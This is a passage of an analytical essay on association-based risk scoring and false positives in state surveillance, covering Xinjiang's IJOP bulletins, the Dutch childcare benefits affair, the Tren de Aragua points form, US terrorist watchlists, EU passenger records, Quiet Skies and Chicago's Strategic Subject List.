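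Group ties were among the inputs. The bulletin says that the risk level and the severity of the response rise when people form what the translation calls a gang and many of its members carry suspicious tags. Other inputs did not involve associates. Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. The Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

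The regional command sent out the names and told local officials to match their response to the "harmful weights" of each person's tags, but the bulletin gives no weights, cut-off or detention quota. It does call for the region to push data to the prefectures "actively and quantitatively", which might refer to a required volume or might just be official style. The evidence for quotas comes mainly from local officials who told Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that they had orders to detain a set share of residents.

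If those reports are right, quotas decided how many people went to the camps. It is only an inference that quotas also changed the platform's threshold. Officials who were short of names could have asked the region for a longer list, but they could also have detained neighbours whom the platform had never flagged. The Chinese government has dismissed the leaked documents as fabrications and describes the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism.

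### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office produced mass false positives without a sophisticated score. It pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and in the 2010s it set up a team to pursue agencies it suspected of organising false claims. When the team suspected a childminding agency, the office could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients at once and demand proof from each family. Staff presumed that 80% of a suspect agency's clients were fraudulent and 20% were honest.

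Being a client of the agency is an association feature of the shared-membership kind, and the presumption turned it into a probability for every family, before anyone had looked at the family's own records. The officials who ran the enforcement supplied the number themselves. It wasn't the output of a model, and so there was no test set on which to measure it. (The tax office also had an automated risk model for selecting individual claims, which is a separate part of the affair.)

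Suppose an agency has 300 client families and the office presumes that 80% of them are dishonest. Stopping every family's allowance takes money from 60 honest families if the presumption is right, and from 240 if only 20% are dishonest. The office could have found out which figure was right by examining 30 families picked at random before it acted against the rest.

Even if the 80% figure had been correct, it might not have been high enough to justify acting. Under the cost formula, acting at 80% makes sense only if wrongly punishing an honest family is less than four times as bad as letting a dishonest one keep the money. The office often reclaimed the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake, and families lost their homes and fell into debt for years. A missed fraud cost the treasury roughly the amount of the allowance, so the harm of wrongly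 punishing a family was very likely at least four times as great.

Enforcement also had savings targets, since the government had paid for extra fraud control expecting it to bring in more than it cost. Money from an honest family that can't find a receipt counts as a saving just as much as money from a fraudster, so false positives helped to meet these targets. Targets for arrests have this flaw to a lesser degree.

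The targets and the 80% presumption are both on record. It is reasonable to infer that the targets led to the presumption, but political anger over earlier benefit fraud could also explain it. The tax office at first defended its approach as a way to stop dishonest agencies. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has since apologised and recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. That total covers the whole affair, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for the 80% presumption.

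### The Tren de Aragua points guide

In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Officers used a points form to decide who was a member. The form became public through a court filing by the ACLU (Romero and Garcia, 2025, *Documents appear to show how Trump admin identifies Venezuelan gang members*). The US Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) contains the form and the Attorney General's instructions for using it, and applies only to Venezuelans aged 14 or over who are not US citizens or permanent residents.

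Someone with eight or more points is validated as a member. With six or seven points, the officer decides but must consult a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. With five or fewer, the officer should not validate the person for now. It is unusually clear who set this threshold, but the two memoranda that accompany the form don't explain where the points came from or give error rates.

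The form has 20 items in six categories. A conviction for gang activity or an admission of membership is worth 10 points, and a gang tattoo is worth 4. The "Association" category has three items worth 2 points each: living with known members, appearing in group photos with at least two of them, and often being seen with them. Contact with known members scores more under "Documents and Communications", where phone calls about the gang's business are worth 10 points and written or electronic messages are worth 6. ASISTA, a group that supports immigrants' lawyers, objects in its *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025) that the messages can apparently be about anything and that eight points are easy to reach through coincidental contacts.

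The guide's safeguard against this is badly placed. If all of a person's points come from symbols and associations, the officer must consult a supervisor and the agency's lawyers before validating them, even at eight points or more. But messages don't count as associations. Luis, an invented example, shares a flat with two cousins whom the government lists as members. He texts them about the rent (6 points), lives with them (2), is in a family photo with them (2) and goes out with them (2). All 12 points come from his cousins, but the consultation rule doesn't apply because some of them are for texts. A supervisor still has to sign the form.

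Adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, with each point multiplying the odds by the same factor. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people officers check is a member, and eight points are meant to bring the probability to 50%. Every 2 points must then multiply the odds by about 5.6, and Luis's 12 points would put his probability of membership at 97%. Now suppose living with two members actually multiplies the odds by 50, but the texts, the photo and the evenings out each multiply them by only 1.2, since nearly everyone who lives with two cousins does these things. His probability is then about 8%. The total could be wrong even if each item were good evidence on its own, because the form counts one household four times.

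The form also doesn't define "known member". If officers count a person they have just validated as a known member, that person becomes a seed, and everyone in the same flat moves closer to eight points. Macskassy and Provost's simulations showed that this can go badly when the first labels are wrong.

The government responds to such worries that the form guides trained officers, that a supervisor may look at all the facts, and that a low score leads to ordinary immigration proceedings, not a finding of innocence. The original March instructions allowed no hearing, appeal or judicial review. After the Supreme Court required notice and a chance to go to court, the amended memorandum of 11 April kept the same thresholds but gave people a reasonable time to challenge their removal through habeas corpus, a court's review of whether a detention is lawful. A court challenge can correct a mistake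 only for people who find a lawyer quickly, and ASISTA notes that they have no right to a free one.

#### Arrest targets

Immigration officers were also under pressure to make large numbers of arrests. In May 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, said publicly that the administration wanted at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. Government lawyers later told a federal court that officers had no arrest quota.

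Miller's figure covered all immigration arrests, of which Tren de Aragua cases were a small part, and there is no sign that it changed the official eight-point threshold. But a quota can have an effect without changing the threshold. Officers under pressure can fill in the form for more people, which lowers the base rate among those they check. They can also read vague items generously, or validate more of the people who score six or seven. The guidance allows officers to arrest someone on a "reasonable belief" and complete the form afterwards, so an arrest can count towards a target before the person has a score. Any claim that these things happened is an inference. It could be tested with the completed forms, particularly by comparing the share of people validated at six, seven and exactly eight points before and after May 2025.

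## Terrorist watchlists and the scoring of air passengers

The US terrorist watchlist is the government's main list of people it thinks may be terrorists. Officials add people one at a time, by judging whether the evidence against each is good enough. They don't total points, as officers who use the Tren de Aragua form must. Border officers, consulates, airport screeners and police check the people they deal with against the list.

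The terrorist watchlist exists because agencies had failed to share names. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, reports that at the time of the September 11 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration's No Fly List had 12 people on it, and the agency didn't know that the State Department had its own list of known and suspected terrorists. In 2003 the government set up a centre under the FBI to run a single list. It has been called the Threat Screening Center since March 2025.

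### How a person gets on the list

Intelligence agencies, law enforcement, embassies and some foreign governments supply the information behind a nomination. The nominating agency reviews the nomination first, then the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI reviews it, and the Threat Screening Center makes the final decision. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the standard they apply. The nominator needs specific information that, taken together, creates a reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, including by preparing for it or helping others with it.

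Reasonable suspicion has no agreed percentage, but it is far below the proof needed for a conviction. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* (2025) objects that a nominator need only think someone might meet the criteria, even if that person probably doesn't. Such a low standard can be justified, because the threshold should be below 50% whenever missing a terrorist is worse than wrongly listing somebody, though how far below depends on what happens to the people listed.

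Even a "known terrorist" may never have been convicted of anything. The FBI's definition includes anyone whom American or foreign authorities have arrested for or charged with a terrorism-related crime, so an arrest serves as a proxy for involvement in terrorism. Under the *2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2014), a leaked manual that the government has since replaced, someone who had been acquitted could stay on the list if the facts still supported a reasonable suspicion. This is defensible up to a point, because jurors can think a defendant is probably guilty and still acquit. Officials were also supposed to disregard arrests that seemed politically motivated or came from an unreliable process.

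The consequences depend on which part of the list a person is in. The table follows GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), which covers "US persons", meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

| Subset | Who is in it | What can follow for US persons |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and pose a threat of certain kinds of attack | No flights to, from, within or over the United States |
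| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria, which are secret | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the No Fly or Selectee criteria | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
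| Watchlist exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but are connected to a known or suspected terrorist | Loss of some travel benefits, closer immigration checks |

The extra test for the No Fly List concerns what a person might do, but it does not require officials to be any surer that their suspicion is correct. Missing a hijacker would do more harm than missing a fundraiser, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence. But there is also a reason to demand stronger evidence, because a flying ban harms an innocent person far more than a second luggage search does.

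Being listed also has consequences outside air travel. Police officers who stop a listed driver are told to approach with caution, call the centre, and not reveal that the person may be on the list. Agencies also consult the list for security clearances, passports and background checks on gun buyers.

The 2013 manual also let a White House official order a whole category of people already in the government's terrorism databases onto the No Fly List for up to 72 hours if there was credible intelligence about a threat. Senior officials could then extend the order for 30 days at a time. Anyone in the category faced a ban for resembling the people described in the intelligence, whatever the evidence about them individually.

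### Relatives and associates

Someone can meet the reasonable suspicion standard because of their associations, but the 2013 manual required more than contact. The nominator needed specific information about the relationship, such as what the two people did together, how often they met and whether the associate seemed to be knowingly helping. Cleaning a suspect's office, repairing his car or delivering his shopping did not count. These rules were sensible because a delivery is no more incriminating than a call to a popular takeaway. Forging a passport for a suspect is stronger evidence, since few innocent people do it.

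The exceptions category covers people for whom officials have no such information. The manual gave two examples, using codes from the government's classified terrorism database. Code 50 was for people who had a "defined relationship" with a known or suspected terrorist but whose involvement in the terrorist's activities was unknown. Code 99 was for people with too little derogatory information against them to meet the standard. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee says exception records now cover relatives and close associates, as well as people who endorse or incite terrorism but whose exact support for it is unknown.

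Code 50 is almost purely an association feature, because the only ground for the record is the person's relationship to a known or suspected terrorist. The listed terrorist is the seed, and the label passes along one link. By GAO's description it should stop there, since people in the exceptions category are neither known nor suspected terrorists. But someone listed as a suspect because of a relationship can be the seed for another person's exception record.

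US immigration law gives the government a reason to keep such records. The law can bar the spouse or child of a foreigner who is inadmissible because of terrorist activity in the previous five years, unless the relative didn't know about the activity or has renounced it. A consular officer can't apply that rule without knowing who is married to whom. The Threat Screening Center therefore sends the exceptions to the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and the Senate staff found that officials use them mainly to decide whether foreigners may enter the country.

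However, the category also includes US citizens, whom the government can't refuse entry. According to GAO, they may lose access to benefits such as PreCheck, which gives approved travellers quicker security checks. Permanent residents may face closer immigration screening and extra vetting for transport security. Officials also use the exceptions to vet applicants for the credential that port workers need to enter secure areas, so a relationship could affect someone's job. An interagency process can approve new uses, so the consequences can grow without new evidence about the people in the records.

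Suppose police abroad arrest a man on a terrorism charge. A court acquits him, but the US government keeps him on its watchlist. His sister lives in Ohio. Officials know nothing about her except that she is his sister, and they give her an exception record. When she applies for PreCheck, she may be turned down and never learn why. Even if she found out, she would struggle to clear her name, because nobody has accused her of doing anything.

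The trade-off is easy to defend for PreCheck alone, because a passenger who is refused only has to join the ordinary queue. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is dangerous might be enough to refuse her. That would be a poor reason to deny someone a visa or keep a dock worker out of a job, but the same record can be used for all three decisions. The agencies have kept the composition of the list secret, so outsiders can't work out how many people are on it only because of a relationship.

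Exception records may also distort public debate. In fiscal year 2023, border officers reported 169 encounters at the Mexican border with people who potentially matched the watchlist. That total can't be read as a count of terrorists. Gigafact's *Were there 169 ‘terror watchlist’ arrests at the US southern border* (2024) points out that not every encounter leads to an arrest, and quotes the border agency's statement that the list now includes "known affiliates of watchlisted individuals".

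### One million people or two

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the US terrorist watchlist contained about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons. Just over a year earlier, CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023) had put the total at about two million, nearly double the number six years before.

Most of the gap probably comes from counting records instead of people. The Senate staff found about 1.8 million records in November 2022, but noted that one person can have several. If the list held 1.1 million people then too, each had 1.6 records on average, and the number of records could easily have approached two million by the end of 2023. CBS's starting point was 1.16 million people in 2017, and by the Board's count that number has hardly changed since.

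Part of the difference could also be a real fall in the number of people listed. The FBI told CBS that it had begun to require more identifying information and would remove people whose files didn't contain enough. According to Just Security, the centre applied a new requirement of this kind to the whole list in 2024. The published figures don't show how many people the centre removed.

In 2014 the Associated Press reported that the government had added 1.5 million names to the watchlist in five years, but an official told The Intercept (*Watch Commander*, 2014) that this total included additional information about people already nominated. He said the list had about 700,000 people on it in November 2013. The watchlist is also easy to confuse with the classified database that feeds it, which held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's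 *The Terrorist Watchlist*.

### Mistaken identity, weak grounds and old records

An innocent traveller can be stopped because she has the same name as someone on the list, because an agency listed her on poor evidence, or because she was listed for a good reason that no longer applies. A more precise date of birth would help her only in the first case.

According to Just Security, the Oversight Board found that 40% of people whom screeners first flag as possible matches turn out to be somebody else. The flag therefore has a precision of 60% for identity, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the correctly matched people are terrorists. The 2013 manual gives the example of a baker in Kabul with the surname Khan, who could be any number of men, so officials needed something like an initial, a street address and the name of the bakery to identify him.

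This problem used to be much worse. In late 2006 an official at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, said that about 30,000 passengers had been wrongly matched in the previous year. Airlines did the matching then, but by 2012 the TSA had taken it over with a system called Secure Flight. The TSA now keeps a list of cleared travellers so that they aren't stopped repeatedly.

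Listing on weak grounds is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. The manual let officials nominate someone based on a single uncorroborated source if they thought it credible. Some listings have no grounds at all. A Stanford doctoral student fought the government in court for nine years before the FBI admitted that an agent had put her on a watchlist by ticking the wrong box. Several lawsuits also allege that agents listed innocent people to pressure them into becoming informants.

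Old records are easier to find, but someone has to look for them. Russ Travers, who helped create the list, told CBS News that it must include many people who have died without the government knowing. Officials said they didn't have enough staff to check every file regularly. The Oversight Board found that the government prioritizes collecting new information over reviewing what it already has.

In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 records that had already been through the centre's own quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. Two years later his office reported that the FBI had been late in removing people from the list in 72% of the closed cases it reviewed, and had failed to nominate the subjects of 15% of the terrorism investigations in its sample. These rates measure poor record-keeping. They don't show how many people on the list were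 not terrorists, because an entry with a misspelt name can still describe a terrorist.

Some watchlist records stay out of date because police don't always send information back. In 12 of 26 GAO interview sessions, state and local forces acknowledged that officers did not always report encounters with people who might be on the list.

### The 289 redress inquiries

A traveller who keeps having trouble can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. US persons sent it about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that 289 of them, or 1.5%, concerned the watchlist. Most of the other travellers had been stopped for reasons such as random selection.

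| Outcome | Inquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change in watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken for someone on the list | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive subset | 9 | 3% |

The 31% figure includes 21 misidentified people who were never on the list, which is one reason it doesn't measure how much of the list is wrong. Without them, the share is 88 out of 268, or 33%. The Oversight Board also reported that about a third of 268 listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 came off the list, so the Board probably looked at nearly the same cases.

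The 268 applicants chose to apply, and they made up less than 5% of the listed US persons. People who know they have done nothing wrong may be more likely to apply, and so may people who fly often. The error rate among 6,000 US persons would be about 1.5% if the 88 people removed were the only ones wrongly listed, and 33% if applicants were typical. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 180 applicants kept on the list, nine of them in a less restrictive subset, may also have been wrongly listed. The agency that nominated each person helped with the review, and most applicants had to argue their case without knowing what information the government had against them.

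A removal doesn't always mean the original decision to list someone was wrong. The person may have since broken off contact with a suspect, for example. GAO's figures also leave out foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the list.

In GAO's sample, about 98.5% of complaints were unrelated to the list, but auditors found only 21 people who had been mistaken for someone on it. This casts doubt on an earlier statement, which CBS attributes to the Department of Homeland Security, that 98% of people who complained were false positives whose names resembled others in the database.

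People banned from flying can ask for more information, and the government gives them reasons where possible. Nine US persons asked during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, one had been moved off the No Fly List to a lower subset and the other eight were still waiting.

### Elhady and Fikre

The right to ask exists because a court ruled that the earlier process, which didn't tell people whether they were on the No Fly List, was unconstitutional. Courts have been less sympathetic to people on the rest of the watchlist. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 US citizens described hours of detention and questioning at the border, in some cases at gunpoint. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that the redress process denied them due process. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021, holding that travel delays and inconvenience did not take away a liberty the Constitution protects.

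Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, had been on the No Fly List. He said that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan in 2010 about the mosque he attended at home, and offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 and argued that this ended his lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had promised only that it would not relist him on the information it had at the time. He might do the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque, and be relisted for them. The Court didn't decide whether the original listing was lawful. (A later section takes up whether people have a right to be judged as individuals.)

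### Whether the list has helped

The strongest argument for the watchlist is that it lets agencies act quickly against someone they already suspect. In May 2010, two days after Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square, officials put him on the No Fly List. He still boarded a plane to Dubai because the airline hadn't checked the updated list, but border officers saw his name among the passengers and arrested him before take-off. A single list shared by agencies in 2001 could also have stopped the two September 11 hijackers the FBI was already looking for.

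The list also failed badly once by omitting someone. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with explosives in his underwear. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the government had enough information to list him but hadn't done so. The government then changed its procedures, and nominations rose. This was a reasonable response to missing him, but it would also have put more innocent people on the list.

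The Senate staff note that no terrorist has brought down a US aircraft since the government expanded its screening. Reinforced cockpit doors and better bomb detection could also explain this, and such attacks were already rare. The absence of attacks therefore doesn't support any particular size for the list. Shahzad's arrest required one name, which investigators already had. Just Security's contributors had called for measures of whether the list is useful, but the Oversight Board did not address this. President Trump dismissed all of the board's Democratic members days after it published its report.

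### European passenger records

A watchlist can find only people who are already on it, so several governments have tried to assess every passenger. Under a 2016 EU law, airlines send national police units the passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which includes the itinerary, payment details, contact details and the names of others on the booking. Computers compare the record with police databases to find known people. They can also look for passengers who fit criteria fixed in advance, such as a route and a method of payment that drug couriers often use. Names and payment details can also provide association features, for example if two passengers paid with the same card.

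According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the law, computers flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019. Staff checked the flags and passed on 0.11% of passengers to the police or other authorities. Out of a million passengers, the computers flagged 5,900 and staff passed on about 1,100, or about 19% of those flagged. Being passed on isn't proof of a crime, so the system's precision for actual criminals must have been lower than 19%.

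Figures from individual countries look much worse. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, reports that Austria's passenger data office received 7.6 million records between February and mid-May 2019 and had about 490 hits a day. That would be roughly 50,000 hits in all, of which staff confirmed 51, or about one in a thousand. In Germany, automatic checks produced 94,098 hits between late August 2018 and the end of March 2019, of which 277, or 0.3%, remained after review. This is partly because booking records often lack a date of birth, so many hits match only on name. Countries may also differ in what they count as a hit and as a confirmation.

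epicenter.works argues that the system harms thousands of innocent passengers, who may face damaging investigations or be refused entry. Its own numbers suggest that this happened far less often in Austria, where airport staff intervened in 30 cases. Almost all the false hits ended at an analyst's desk. They wasted the analysts' time and exposed passengers' data to extra scrutiny, but that is a much smaller harm than a police interview. The group is also wrong that greater accuracy can't solve the problem, since a low enough false positive rate would, though name matching is a long way from achieving one.

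The EU Court of Justice considered the law in 2022 in case C-817/19, which the Belgian Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, had brought. It observed that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had turned out to be false positives. It nevertheless upheld the law, largely because staff review every match before anyone acts on it, and it added strict conditions:

- The criteria have to target people who may reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as against.
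- Police units may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human review.
- Countries can't keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months they need objective evidence that a particular passenger poses a risk.
- A country may cover all flights within the EU only if it faces a real terrorist threat. Otherwise it has to choose particular routes or airports.

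The Court was concerned that reviewers might be unable to tell why a self-learning program had flagged someone. If they can't, they have no way to reject a bad match and the passenger has no way to challenge it. It is arguable whether the ruling applies to a model that developers train once and then freeze, because nothing in it changes without human review. Reviewers might still be unable to interpret such a model.

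### Quiet Skies

The TSA ran a programme called Quiet Skies for several years before the public heard of it in 2018. It applied to passengers who weren't on the watchlist. Analysts wrote rules based on intelligence about how terrorists travelled, and the border agency's computer system applied the rules to bookings. Anyone who matched a rule got extra screening, and air marshals could be assigned to watch them on the plane. According to internal documents that *The Boston Globe* published in 2018, the checks covered travel patterns and affiliations. A passenger could stay on the Quiet Skies list for up to 90 days or three encounters, whichever came first.

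Marshals recorded whether the passenger slept, sweated, went to the toilet or stared at people. Nervous flyers do most of these things too.

TSA officials told congressional staff in 2018 that marshals had recently watched about 5,000 US citizens on domestic flights, and that none had merited further scrutiny. If the marshals would have recognised a real threat, this result means the rules' precision was very unlikely to be above 0.06%. But they may not have been able to, because a plotter on a practice trip would probably behave like everybody else. In that case the TSA had no good way to find out whether the rules worked.

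In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general similarly found that the TSA had not planned or managed Quiet Skies properly and had no adequate measures to show that it made flying safer. The agency also had not always followed its own rules for handling passengers' data.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. She said it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack, and she accused the previous administration of using it for political purposes. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that the lack of a foiled attack is weak evidence by itself. A better reason for closing the programme is that it had no measure of success after so many years and so much money. Its end removed only a small part of the system. Passengers still go through Secure Flight, and Senate staff had counted at least 22 reasons why an American might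 get additional screening or be prevented from travelling.

### The FBI's 2026 request for predictive tools

In March 2026 the FBI asked technology companies for information about tools that could help the Threat Screening Center. The magazine Reason, which obtained the documents, reported in July that one of the six requirements was predictive modelling. When new data arrives, the system would have to compare it with existing records for "similarity, pattern alignment, and attribute correlation" and predict where more relevant information might be found in other databases.

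The quoted passage describes predicting where to look for more information, which doesn't quite support Reason's conclusion that the centre wants AI to predict who might be a terrorist. This could be as simple as noticing that two agencies have files on the same man. It could also become the first step in nominating new people to the list, if analysts searched for anyone who resembled or shared an address with those already on it. The FBI declined to comment. A request for information is an early stage and may not lead to a contract.

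The documents mention a presidential memorandum called NSPM-7, but two memoranda have that name because President Trump restarted the numbering in his second term. The first, from 2017, expanded the sharing of information about people on watchlists between agencies. The second, from September 2025, deals with domestic terrorism and organised political violence, and lists views such as "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity" among its concerns. According to Reason, the request probably refers to the 2017 memorandum, which fits the subject much better. Reason also reports that the centre is helping to carry out the 2025 one.

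The choice of memorandum would matter a great deal if the centre started scoring people. Political opinions would be very weak evidence, because millions of Americans who will never hurt anyone dislike capitalism. Existing watchlist records would also be poor training data. They include people listed by mistake, people acquitted in court, and the relatives in the exceptions category, and a model would be trained on all of them unless the FBI took care to exclude them.

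## Police lists of people likely to shoot or be shot

Police lists of people at risk of gun violence are easier to check than the US terrorist watchlist, because nearly everyone who gets shot ends up in police records. Nobody outside the government can say how many people on the watchlist are terrorists. In Chicago, researchers have counted how many of the highest-scoring people were later shot, and in the best forecast so far it was one in six. That rate is high enough for deciding whom to offer a job and a counsellor, but far too low for deciding whom to arrest.

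### Gunshot victims and the people arrested with them

The research behind Chicago's lists came largely from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who used arrest records to map who commits crimes with whom. Two people are linked if the police arrested them for the same offence. Papachristos and Wildeman (2014), in *Network exposure and homicide victimization in an African American community*, studied 3,718 people linked in this way. One connected group, with less than 4% of the neighbourhood's population, accounted for 41% of its gun homicides. A person's odds of being killed fell by 57% with each extra link separating them from a homicide victim, so someone directly linked to a victim had about 5.4 times the odds of someone three links away.

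*Tragic, but not random*, a 2015 follow-up by Papachristos and colleagues, found that 70% of Chicago's nonfatal gunshot victims belonged to networks containing less than 6% of the city's population. Members of these networks were therefore more than 36 times as likely to be shot as other residents. But part of this gap has nothing to do with their links to each other, because police had arrested every member at least once, and people with arrest records are shot more often anyway.

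A fairer comparison is with other people who have been arrested. Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017), in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, examined a single connected network of 138,163 people, about 30% of everyone arrested in Chicago between 2006 and early 2014. About 7% of the people in the network were shot. Among arrested people outside it, the rate was at most about 1.5%, even if every other gunshot victim in the city had an arrest record. The higher risk in the network could still reflect people's own behaviour, since someone with ten arrests is more likely than someone with one to have been arrested with another person.

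Green and colleagues modelled shootings as an infection, with each shooting raising the risk for the victim's associates, especially close ones and soon afterwards. The model attributed 63% of 11,123 shootings to this process, with an average gap of 125 days between a shooting and the one it led to. That share depends on the model being right, because two friends who sell drugs on the same dangerous corner may both get shot there without either having raised the other's risk.

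The researchers also used the model to pick the 1,382 people at highest risk each day. Those lists included the victims of 728 of the shootings, or 6.5%, against 475 for a model that used only demographic facts such as age, sex and neighbourhood. So links improved the predictions by about half. But 728 shootings over more than eight years is about one every four days, and on a given day a listed person had roughly a 1 in 5,700 chance of being shot. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, also point out that this was not a true forecast, because the model used some co-arrests that had not yet happened on the day in question and was tested on the data it had been fitted to.

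In slides about the study, Green and colleagues recommended offering likely victims social services instead of putting them under more police surveillance.

### The first Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department used federal money to have the Illinois Institute of Technology build a series of models, whose output became known as the Strategic Subject List. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

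That version had just two inputs, both association features. Suppose the police arrested Andre and Ben together in 2010 and somebody murdered Ben in 2012. Andre then had a first-degree link to a murder victim. Carl, whom the police had arrested with Andre but never with Ben, had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links of both kinds over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and made the estimated risk rise faster as links added up. It estimated some people's risk at thousands of times that of the general public. The developers attributed this partly to the shape of the fitted curve, and capped the score at "500+".

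The score was an estimate of a person's risk of being murdered. It was not an estimate of whether he would murder anyone.

In March 2013 the department sent district commanders a list of 426 people, whom headquarters staff had chosen using both the scores and their own intelligence information. The staff had left out many people with similar scores, so Saunders and colleagues could compare the listed people with unlisted ones, weighted to match them on age, arrest history and other characteristics.

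Three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7%, were murdered in the following year. That is about 47 times the rate for the whole city, which had 405 murders among about 2.7 million people. The paper reports a ratio of 233 to the average resident, but its comparison is with residents who had no criminal record. More than 99% of the people on the list were not murdered that year, and 402 of the victims were not on it. The scoring may not have worked better than picking people at random from those with at least one link to a murder victim. About 0.36% of the 17,754 unlisted people with such a link were killed, so a random 426 of them would have included one or two victims.

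### How likely victims became suspects

Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline began before the list existed.

Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and it was the study's only gun-violence outcome that differed significantly, so chance could be part of the explanation. The way police used the list may also have contributed. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most told officers to make contact. Listed people were about 50% more likely than similar unlisted people to have a recorded street contact. Department staff told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible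 suspects.

Police had come to use a list of people at risk of being murdered as a list of possible shooting suspects. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped to solve shootings, and they found no sign that the list led to more of them. But an arrest is only a proxy for having fired a gun, and about 98% of the listed people were not arrested for a shooting in that year. An officer who picked a suspect from the list with no other evidence would nearly always pick the wrong person.

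They concluded that false positives matter little if the treatment is benign and cheap, but can become "a huge problem" if it is invasive and harmful. The department had made its list without deciding which kind of treatment the people on it would receive.

### Later versions of the score

Version 5 of the Chicago Police Department's risk model no longer used co-arrest counts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs that replaced them, including age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and the number of times a person had been shot or assaulted. Gang affiliation was the only remaining association feature, and version 6 dropped it. According to a news analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database, gang membership had little predictive effect, while being the victim of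 a shooting or assault predicted gun violence far better than an arrest for weapons possession did. The score now summarized a person's own police record, although the department's training material for commanders still described the co-arrest input.

The Illinois Institute of Technology said that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved model were involved in gun violence within 18 months. "Involved" covered offenders as well as victims, so this figure can't be compared directly with the first version's 0.7% for murder. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5.

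Meanwhile the number of people with scores had grown enormously, reaching 399,412 by July 2018. Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received one. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested.

Some officers did not find a low score reassuring, though they should have. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. In March 2015 officers began mentioning the scores in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read, and the department sometimes sent them to prosecutors. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019.

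The department used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", which were meant to connect them with social services. But anyone who received one could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. The inspector general objected that this could effectively punish people for offences they had not been convicted of, because the scores counted arrests whether or not a conviction followed. The department shut the programme down in November 2019, two months before the inspector general's review came out.

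### Heller and colleagues' forecast

The best case for prediction comes from Heller and colleagues, who used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people. They trained their model on earlier years and forecast who would be shot in the 18 months from April 2018, using only what the police knew by then. They chose being shot as the outcome because Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds. In the early 2010s fewer than 10% of the city's nonfatal shootings led to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests would have missed most of the people who fired.

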